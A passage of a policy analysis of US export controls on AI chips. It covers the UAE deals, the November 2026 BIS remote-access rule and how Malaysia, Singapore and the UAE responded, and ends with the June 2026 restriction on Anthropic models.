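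Negotiators can fit the terms to the country. The Framework set the same quota for every middle-tier country, while the UAE agreement divided the chips between American operators and a local company. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. That helps with security, because the operator is subject to US law wherever its data centre is. Negotiators can also address a particular weakness. Under President Biden, G42 promised to unwind its ties with Huawei as part of a partnership with Microsoft, a change that would not have been required under any general rating of the UAE's laws.

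Negotiation also gives the United States leverage, because it can release chips in instalments and hold back the next one if the other side breaks a promise. G42 received permission for 35,000 chips in November 2025, about a third of the 100,000 a year planned for it, and the approval it received in July 2026 had an expiry date. A government that has passed an audit and received a permanent right to chips has less reason to keep up its efforts.

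The administration also argued more broadly that the Gulf deals helped the United States compete with China. Sacks claimed that they kept China out of the region, while Biden's policy had pushed countries towards China. The Middle East Institute argued that the United States needed partners abroad to build more total computing power than China. Huawei, however, had offered Emirati customers only a few thousand older Ascend chips and remote access to better ones in China, and had made little progress by July 2025. Sacks and others treated the offer as a reason to move quickly. Some officials concluded instead that Huawei could not supply enough chips to compete. If so, the United States could have held out for stricter terms.

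Speed is the least convincing advantage of negotiation. American companies waited at least four months after the May agreement for their first licences, and G42 waited six, which frustrated some Emirati officials. By comparison, the FAA's last reassessment of Thailand took about five months, including corrections. But negotiation did let the two leaders announce a deal within days of the tiers ending, long before anyone could have set up an international audit.

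### The case against

The most obvious objection is that there is no published standard. Other governments can read about the investment the UAE promised, but they cannot find out which export-control measures satisfied BIS. When Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, it could not have learned from the Gulf agreements how much credit to expect. Secrecy also makes it hard for Congress or the public to judge whether a country has kept its commitments. Governments may have good reasons to keep the details of a data centre's defences secret, but those reasons do not apply to the general requirements, which BIS had published for validated end users in 2025.

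A second objection is that a rich government can buy better terms. A country with large sovereign wealth funds can match investment dollar for dollar, but Kenya could not. If Kenya had the better customs service, more chips would then go to the country where they were more likely to go missing. Supporters could reply that the UAE is also buying far more chips than Kenya would, and that the required investment grows with the size of the order. But even a small matching investment could be hard for a poor country that has to borrow to build its own data centre.

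Investment also weakens the leverage that negotiation is supposed to provide. Suppose BIS discovered in 2027 that chips were leaking from Abu Dhabi to China. To punish the UAE, it would have to stop shipments, and under a dollar-for-dollar match the UAE could then stop the corresponding investment in the United States. States expecting new data centres would oppose officials who wanted to enforce the rules, and so would some of the largest American companies, which would have their own equipment in the UAE.

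## The November 2026 rule and its test of a country's export controls

On 19 November 2026, four months after it upgraded the UAE, BIS began to require licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It told exporters that the quality of those countries' export controls would affect its licensing decisions. The requirement is part of a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also sets the same limit in every country on how much computing power data centres may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

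The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote at most part of the rule. Its announcement dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS has export control officers abroad and is probably best placed to know how well a foreign customs service works, yet officials outside BIS seem to have decided which countries to name.

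### Renting instead of buying

As BIS tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them openly in a neighbouring country, so they had little reason to buy smuggled ones.

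So a country could import a suspicious number of chips without any servers going missing. Better customs checks would not have stopped the renting, because the chips stayed where the exporter had sent them. This is why the rule has separate requirements for data centres and for destinations. The explanation also does not cover Brazil, which is not among the importers the article names.

### The worldwide requirement for data centres

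An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s and applies to the computing power available to the restricted companies, regardless of the data centre's size. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads.

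WilmerHale called the threshold notably low and noted that the Diffusion Framework's small-order exception allowed more than twice as much without a licence. BIS wants to prevent the training and running of advanced models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. But 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Framework began to control a model. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of the largest training runs, including to customers who are fine-tuning a model or running one for their users.

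The new requirement overlaps with the older headquarters rule, which BIS says already applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The older rule is based on the customer's share of the computing power and the new one on the absolute amount, so one can apply when the other does not. The table assumes that the Chinese customer rents the chips and did not pay for their purchase.

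| Size of data centre | Chinese customer rents | Older headquarters rule, as BIS reads it | New data-centre requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 300 H100s | Applies (60 per cent) | Does not apply (4.7 million TPP) |
| 10,000 H100s | 500 H100s | Does not apply (5 per cent) | Does not apply (7.9 million TPP) |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | Does not apply (10 per cent) | Applies (15.8 million TPP) |
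| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 H100s | Applies (60 per cent) | Applies (95 million TPP) |

Holland & Knight noted that a data centre may need a licence even when access is indirect, for example when a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. The exporter must therefore find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

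The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator in Frankfurt takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS will treat the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no server has moved, and the operator will need permission. American companies are not exempt. Operators already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

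The requirement has one large exclusion. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content to users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping site can keep renting chips in Malaysia to decide which shoes to show its customers. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

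BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) took this to mean that BIS would be open to issuing licences, but said the rule left questions unresolved, including which factors BIS would consider. Neither that analysis nor WilmerHale's mentions any role for the host government's own controls.

### The requirement for five countries

The rule requires a licence for exports to the five named countries, based on the destination alone. A hospital in Jakarta would need a licence to get a few H100s for medical imaging, even if it had no Chinese customers. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a company in Kuala Lumpur cannot resell its servers to another Malaysian company without a licence. Most licence exceptions are unavailable.

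BIS considers these applications case by case, too, but here the rule does give factors. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) both report that BIS will look at:

- US national security and foreign policy;
- the effectiveness of the country's export control regime;
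- the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement.

The second and third factors both rate export-control standing, but they measure different things. A government may have strict laws and competent courts, yet take months to answer when BIS asks about a missing shipment. Another may let American officials visit any warehouse but have no legal power to seize what they find. None of the factors concerns AI oversight standing, so passing a good AI law would gain a country nothing under these two.

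The November 2026 rule comes closer than any earlier US chip rule to making a government's own conduct count. The Framework rewarded unspecified assurances, and the UAE's upgrade rested on a one-off explanation given afterwards. Now an exporter with an order from Thailand can argue that Thai controls have improved, and BIS has said in advance that this argument is relevant.

Oddly, BIS applies the test only to the five. For most destinations that already needed a licence, it kept the old review policies, which depend on the older Country Groups.

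| Company ordering H100s for its own country | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company | No | None |
| Saudi or Vietnamese company | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Singaporean or Brazilian company | Yes | Case by case, with the factors above |
| Chinese company | Yes | Case by case if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions (presumption of denial for faster chips such as the B200) |

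A Singaporean buyer is now in a worse position than a Vietnamese one, even though Singapore has long been in Country Group A:6. This is because Vietnam was on an older list with a more generous default. The rule does not require BIS to have found that Vietnam's export controls are better than Singapore's.

### How BIS would measure effectiveness

The accounts by Steptoe, the National Law Review, Legal 500 and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) don't mention a method for judging whether a country's controls are effective, such as a checklist, required evidence or weights for the factors. The first factor, national security and foreign policy, is broad enough to outweigh the other two whenever officials want it to.

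In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the five countries on the list had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later called the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, since a risk can be higher than normal and still acceptable. The summary gives no figures for lost chips and no reasons for choosing each country.

A finding that a country is high-risk may also reflect how much trade it handles rather than how well its government enforces the rules. Singapore could have the best customs officers in Asia and still see more diversion than Latvia, because far more goods pass through its port. BIS has not said whether it lists countries by the volume of chips at risk or by how well they police those chips. Under the first standard, a large trading hub might stay on the list however well it performs, while under the second, better enforcement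 should eventually get it off.

To add a country, the Commerce Secretary need only consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The law firms describe no procedure for removing one. BIS could amend its rule, as it did for the UAE, but a government seeking such a change would not know what it had to show. By contrast, the Financial Action Task Force agrees a plan with each country on its grey list, and the FAA gave Thailand 36 findings to correct.

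In the meantime, a government that improves its controls should see more of its companies' licence applications succeed, even if the country stays on the list. But this reward will be hard to observe because BIS does not normally publish its decisions on individual licences. If BIS turns down a Brazilian company, Brazilian officials may not learn whether the cause was their own customs service, the company's customers or a trade dispute.

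Leaving the test loose at first has some advantages. A government can satisfy a checklist on paper, and case-by-case review lets BIS use secret intelligence that it could not publish. But BIS could keep that intelligence secret and still publish general criteria, for example whether a country has the power to stop re-exports, how often it inspects data centres and how quickly it responds to American requests.

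### The exemption for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Microsoft can therefore ship H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. As the National Law Review words the exemption, a Malaysian company hosting servers for an American tenant might also qualify.

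In return, BIS gets a monthly report, due by the first business day of the following month. The report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its control-list entry and TPP, the quantity and the date. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns this duty to the American recipient, but A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assign it to the exporter or other supplier. The second reading seems more likely, since the supplier would otherwise need the licence.

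BIS will learn from these reports who received how many chips, but only after the chips have shipped, and the reports don't show whether the chips are still there a year later. The exemption relies instead on the parent company being subject to American courts, much as the approved list for the UAE does. It also leaves the data-centre requirement in place, so Microsoft, like anyone else, would need a licence to rent 1,000 of its Malaysian H100s to a Chinese AI developer.

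The exemption reduces the rule's impact on the host government, but it also weakens that government's incentive to improve its export controls. Malaysia can still attract American data centres, with their jobs and electricity contracts, without hiring more inspectors. The companies that depend on Malaysia's export-control standing are mostly Malaysian or from foreign countries other than the United States. A government that mainly wants investment may decide that American operators are enough, while one that wants a domestic AI industry has more reason to improve its rating.

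### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The rule also contains a threat that is not limited to the five. The Commerce Department will monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for chips or downgrading their status in the export control system. It may also put foreign people and companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

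Import restrictions would be a much blunter penalty than any in the earlier chip rules. They could hit Brazilian coffee growers or Thai tyre makers, who have nothing to do with AI. That might make trade ministries, which often have more influence than the export licensing office, care about chip smuggling. But the rating of export controls could also become part of ordinary trade disputes. A president who already wanted tariffs on a country's goods would have a new reason to find that the country tolerated evasion.

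It is harder to prove that a government "tolerates" evasion than that its enforcement is weak. The word suggests that the government knows about the evasion and lets it continue, but many governments do not know which customers a data centre serves. A government may also see nothing wrong with renting computers to a Chinese company, because this can be legal under local law. With this threat, the department is in effect asking foreign governments to help enforce an American restriction that their own parliaments may never have adopted. The department has only promised to consider these responses, so none of them is automatic.

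### Chip designers

A third part of the rule covers chip designers and the factories that make their chips. BIS presumes that certain chips made with the most advanced processes are restricted data-centre chips, and the factory must overcome that presumption before it can ship them more freely. The new rule removes two of the ways to do so if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries or in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. In those cases, the designer must generally have BIS approval or qualify as "authorized".

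Factories also now need a licence to supply the most powerful chips to any destination if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight pointed out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot qualify as authorised. Israel, which has a large chip-design industry, is in neither group. An Israeli designer without existing approval would face immediate disruption, though Holland & Knight did not report any finding by BIS that Israel's export controls were poor.

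### What changed from the Diffusion Framework

The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework. It removes the country tiers and quotas, the control on model weights, the exceptions for first-tier buyers and small orders, and validated end user status for data centres. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its direct-product rule, an exception for chip manufacturing, and the general validated end user scheme.

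| | Diffusion Framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where the destination triggers a licence requirement for H100s | All, with an exception for the first tier | About 45, up from about 40 |
| Stated reason for less favourable terms | General grounds for choosing the first tier | Risk of diversion in the five added countries |
| National quota | About 49,900 H100s for each middle-tier country | None |
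| What a government could do | Give assurances to raise the quota | Improve enforcement and cooperation with BIS |
| What a local company could do | Seek validated end user status | Apply for each licence |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence | No general exception in the five countries |

The November rule is much lighter than the Framework for most of the world. A Polish company that wants 60,000 H100s needs no licence, as long as it does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. BIS also gives a reason for singling out the five countries, which it never did for the countries it left out of the Framework's first tier. Malaysia can dispute a finding of diversion risk, even one stated without detail.

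The rule compares less well with the Framework for buyers in the five countries. Under the Framework, a Singaporean company could have bought 1,000 H100s a year by signing a certificate. Now it has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision it cannot easily predict. A Malaysian company that wants 60,000 is perhaps better off, because BIS can approve the whole order without being limited by a national quota. But the company can no longer earn a standing approval by building a secure data centre. It can presumably describe its guards and customer checks in each application, though the factors the law firms list concern its government.

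BIS had complained in May 2025 that the Framework damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. The new rule downgrades five named countries, including Malaysia, even though Malaysia had introduced its own permit requirement for American AI chips sixteen months earlier.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

The rule's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a separate rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the same month, the Act authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. A server is an item, but providing time on one is a service, and BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology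 to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud computing. The bill has had some support from both parties, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. From BIS's support for the bill, WilmerHale inferred that the agency had thought it needed a new law, and concluded that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency may back a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has.

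BIS's position is strongest for new shipments. The Act lets it restrict exports for end uses that threaten national security, and blocking chip shipments to a data centre that will serve the Chinese military's suppliers is a fairly ordinary use of that power. Its position is weaker for chips already installed. When an operator in Johor signs a Chinese customer, no goods cross a border or change hands, so BIS has to call the new contract a transfer. Its position is weakest for services already running before 19 November. WilmerHale noted that the rule requires these operators to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift.

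BIS's claim that the headquarters rule has covered majority remote use since 2023 is just as disputed. The National Law Review's *Toaster* article mocked the claim as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework's limits on rented computing. An operator that relied on that announcement may now have to decide whether to report itself.

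The five-country requirement does not share this problem, because it covers physical chips and servers being shipped to a destination. A court could therefore strike down the limits on remote access without affecting the test of export controls. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the procedures that companies use to challenge federal rules, so a court may not consider the matter until a company contests a penalty.

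BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, though the rule already applies. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Legal 500 also asked what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence but has no answer when its 90 days run out. Foreign governments can comment too, and the five on the list could ask BIS what evidence would persuade it that their controls are effective.

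## How importing countries have responded

Malaysia and Singapore had acted against chip diversion more than a year before BIS put them on its list of five. Malaysia began requiring permits to export some AI chips, and Singapore charged people with lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The UAE made promises to the US government and was later placed in the most favoured Country Group.

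| Government | US pressure | Response | US treatment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | January 2025: lawmakers urge strict licensing for countries that do not stop shipments to China | February 2025: raids and first fraud charges | November 2026: licence requirement |
| UAE | May 2025: talks over access to chips | May 2025: promises on security rules and investment | July 2026: move to Country Group A:5 |
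| Malaysia | Early July 2025: reports of planned chip restrictions | 14 July 2025: permit rule | November 2026: licence requirement |
| Malaysia | November 2026: expected new controls and alleged diversion | 12 November 2026: plan for a disclosure law | Talks continue |

None of these measures tells an AI developer what it may build or release, so none of them improved a country's AI oversight standing.

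### Malaysia's permit for chips leaving the country

In early July 2025, the press reported that Washington was considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia announced its permit rule a week later (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). The trade ministry said "all exports, transships and transits" of powerful US-made AI chips now needed a permit (SpaceDaily, 2025, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*).

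The directive itself is narrower, because Malaysia issued it under a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may support such weapons or a deal with someone involved in them. The ministry then decides whether they need a permit. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), on a plain reading an exporter with no such suspicion does not have to notify anyone, although the ministry might insist on notice anyway. A trader sending servers to a Shenzhen company that makes shopping software could therefore argue that the directive does not apply.

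Malaysia's controls, where they apply, rely heavily on American rules. Malaysia copied its main chip category from the US entry 3A090, and anyone applying for a permit must supply a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. This in effect gives the United States a veto over permits for American chips. Under Malaysian law, someone who knowingly fails to give notice faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.4 million). The maximum fine for a company is twice that, which is small compared with a $100 million shipment, so the prison term is probably the better deterrent.

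Malaysia acted after pressure from Washington to stem the flow of chips to China, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But it also wanted lower tariffs. In October 2025 the two governments signed a trade agreement that included cooperation on export controls, according to the US trade representative's fact sheet *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Some Malaysians evidently disliked this part, because the trade ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) addresses whether it undermined the country's sovereignty. Malaysia had introduced its permit rule three months before the agreement, so officials may have had tariffs in mind as well as chips.

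In February 2026 the US Supreme Court undermined the legal basis of the tariffs, and in March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the trade agreement "null and void", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). Malaysia kept the permit rule, which helps separate the two motives a little. But it still had reasons to avoid a trade dispute. Washington had opened new trade investigations that included Malaysia, and the two sides will be negotiating tariffs into early 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026).

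It is hard to tell whether Malaysia's permit rule stopped any smuggling. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $800 million of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026, according to ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026). The rule did not cover these purchases, since Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and would apply only if someone sent the chips on to another country. The trade ministry apparently had no running record of where the chips were, because in November 2026, sixteen months into the rule, it was still checking with customs whether anyone had sent them on, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

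### Malaysia plans to count its chips

US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over possible diversion to China. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the espionage allegations. On 12 November Johari announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. The government also wanted to know each data centre's operator and location. Johari said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*.

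Yet Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If it had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law it might have broken. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. YTL Power, the Malaysian company named as the data centre's owner, called suggestions that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". If the New York Times report was right, Alibaba could have used the chips without moving them out of Malaysia, and neither the permit rule nor a customs search would have detected it.

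The disclosure law could fill this gap if it covers customers as well as chips. In late November Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers but planned to collect them under the new requirements, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027. Operators with large Chinese customers need a US licence by 17 February, so most will probably have to answer BIS's questions before Malaysia's.

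Someone also has to check what the operators declare. According to The Vanguard USA, the technology site Tom's Hardware argued that electricity use can reveal discrepancies but cannot show how many chips a building contains. A data centre that declared 10,000 GPUs and used almost no power would raise suspicion, but one that had sold 500 of them and installed older chips in their place might not. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

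Malaysia has its own reasons to collect the electricity figures. Data centres are officially forecast to use 11 per cent of the country's power in 2027 and 21 per cent by 2050 (The Straits Times, *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*), and the government plans to bill operators for capacity they reserve but do not use. The GPU count is a measure to improve Malaysia's export-control standing. It is harder to explain without American pressure, especially as Johari limited it to GPUs under US export controls. A register of large chip clusters would also help an AI regulator find developers to supervise, but the ministers have not proposed asking what anyone trains on the chips.

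### Singapore prosecutes the lie, not the export

In January 2025, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing requirements for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. Singapore had drawn suspicion because Nvidia's accounts attributed about 22 per cent of its quarterly revenue to the country. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, explained to parliament in February that the figure reflected where customers were billed. Products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*, so most of the chips sold through Singapore never pass through its customs.

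On 26 February, Singapore authorities raided 22 locations, and by the next day they had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that ended up in Malaysia. Officials did not know whether the servers had stayed there. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and the newest charges concerned 917 servers worth over $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Police had also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow valued at about S$55 million, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

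The charges are for fraud and handling the proceeds of crime. Singapore did not adopt a new export rule, and Tan told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Prosecutors therefore have a case only if someone lied, so they could charge a buyer who deceived Dell about the final user but not a company that honestly rented its servers to a Chinese customer.

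The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that the United States had not asked for it, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. This may well be true, and Singapore has long had an interest in its reputation for honest business. Still, the raids came only weeks after the lawmakers' letter. Tan had mentioned both motives, saying the country needed access to the best technology and a business environment with integrity.

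Singapore and US officials jointly inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. But Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the FBI and the US Department of Justice had given it little help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. When BIS judges how well Singapore coordinates with it on enforcement, Singapore could reasonably reply that American agencies have been slow too.

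On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia advised its data centres to exclude the listed companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working on a way for America to "do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he added. He was offering American investigators information and access, which would improve Singapore's cooperation with BIS without changing its laws.

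### The UAE's commitments

The UAE promised more than either of them. It pledged to align its national security rules on export controls with American ones, and it made a pledge on facility security at the new campus. It also accepted limits on its cooperation with China, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper by two University of Surrey researchers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). They regard this as a concession in return for being close to the leading American developers, and note that the chips and much of the expertise remain American.

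Chip access is a plausible motive for all of this, but the UAE also wanted defence equipment and a place in the American market.

Malaysia had published a rule, Singapore had brought several prosecutions, and the UAE had made promises backed by money and a military partnership. BIS restricted Malaysia and Singapore and gave the UAE a more favorable status. More chips may have been at risk in South-East Asia, and BIS might have acted sooner if Malaysia and Singapore had done nothing. But these results give other governments little reason to spend money on export inspectors.

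### Where Malaysia drew the line

Malaysia's public reaction to the November rule was mild at first. "We will comply," its second finance minister said on 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then raised his concerns with Donald Trump at a meeting in Manila. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a rule that American companies making chips in the country could export them only to the United States, but not a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

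Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule deals with chips shipped there, so he seems to have been describing a wider trade negotiation. Like Johari, though, he would let Washington set terms only for American companies and products. Malaysia will have to decide whether Johari's promise not to count GPUs outside US controls applies to all of Huawei's chips, because BIS believes that some of them needed American permission too.

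Malaysia would find it hard to give up either American or Chinese investment. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved. American investors contributed about RM60 billion and Chinese investors about RM38 billion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The damage from the US rule looks manageable for the economy as a whole. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case, with data centres facing six months of disruption and builders postponing a quarter of the capacity under construction, growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower. Individual companies could be hurt more. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value in a few days in November, before BIS had announced the rule.

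Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he did not threaten to buy chips elsewhere.

### How many chips go astray, and how many stay and are rented

The largest recent figure for smuggling comes from a US prosecution. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. That would be roughly 70,000 chips if each chip and its share of a server cost about $35,000. The figure covers only what prosecutors allege they found in one case, so it is a poor guide to total smuggling, and a court may find a smaller amount.

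The 917 servers in the newest Singapore charges are a smaller batch and perhaps a less powerful one. They cost about $110,000 each, or a little over $100 million in total, whereas a server with eight H100s has usually sold for well over $200,000. The authorities say only that the machines may have contained Nvidia chips, and some may have been ordinary servers.

Renting could easily be larger than smuggling. People in the Malaysian industry estimated in November 2026 that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 700 megawatts could power 350,000 AI chips. The true number is surely much lower, because many of these data centres host online shops and social networks on standard servers. But even if AI chips used only a tenth of the power, 35,000 of them would be serving Chinese customers,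 about 46 times the number of H100s that one data centre may now rent to such customers without a licence.

All of this is based on an informal estimate, because Malaysia has never required data centres to disclose their customers. Nvidia does ask its cloud partners for some customer information, and it tells them to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent, just below the 50 per cent at which BIS considers the headquarters rule to apply.

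These figures suggest that the United States has had more influence over the export of chips than over their use. Within a week of the threatening reports, Malaysia wrote a rule about chips leaving the country. It did not restrict renting chips to Chinese companies, which is legal and profitable there, and BIS eventually imposed that limit itself.

### Huawei and other suppliers

A government can refuse American terms more easily if it can buy good chips from someone else. In June 2025 Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. By his estimate, Huawei's entire output for the year would have been less than half of the 500,000 chips a year that Washington planned to approve for the UAE alone. Kessler was defending his own bureau's controls, and Huawei may have expanded a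 good deal since then. But Huawei offered Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips, which is consistent with a shortage.

Malaysian analysts do not expect the turn to Chinese hardware that Microsoft's Brad Smith predicted in 2025. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*, in The Business Times, reports that Kenanga Investment Bank expected demand for data centres to stay strong and shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. An analyst at RHB, another bank, thought cloud companies might spread their orders over several chip suppliers. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia would make them less reliant on a single company, but they would still depend just as much on Washington. Both banks were writing for investors before the rule took effect, and neither tried to predict what Huawei could offer in three years.

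### When Anthropic switched off its models

In June 2026 foreign governments found that Washington could cut off finished AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before the company provided its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, some of whom shared offices in the United States. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International users regained access to the more widely used model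 on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The department had published no criteria for such an order and at first made no exception for allies. Users in a country with perfect customs checks, secure data centres and a strict AI law would still have lost access. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why friendly governments want an alternative, but leading AI models are much harder to copy than a satellite system. A satellite system can last for decades, but a developer has to train a better model every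 year or so, and a leading training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster for training a leading model also draws at least 25 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

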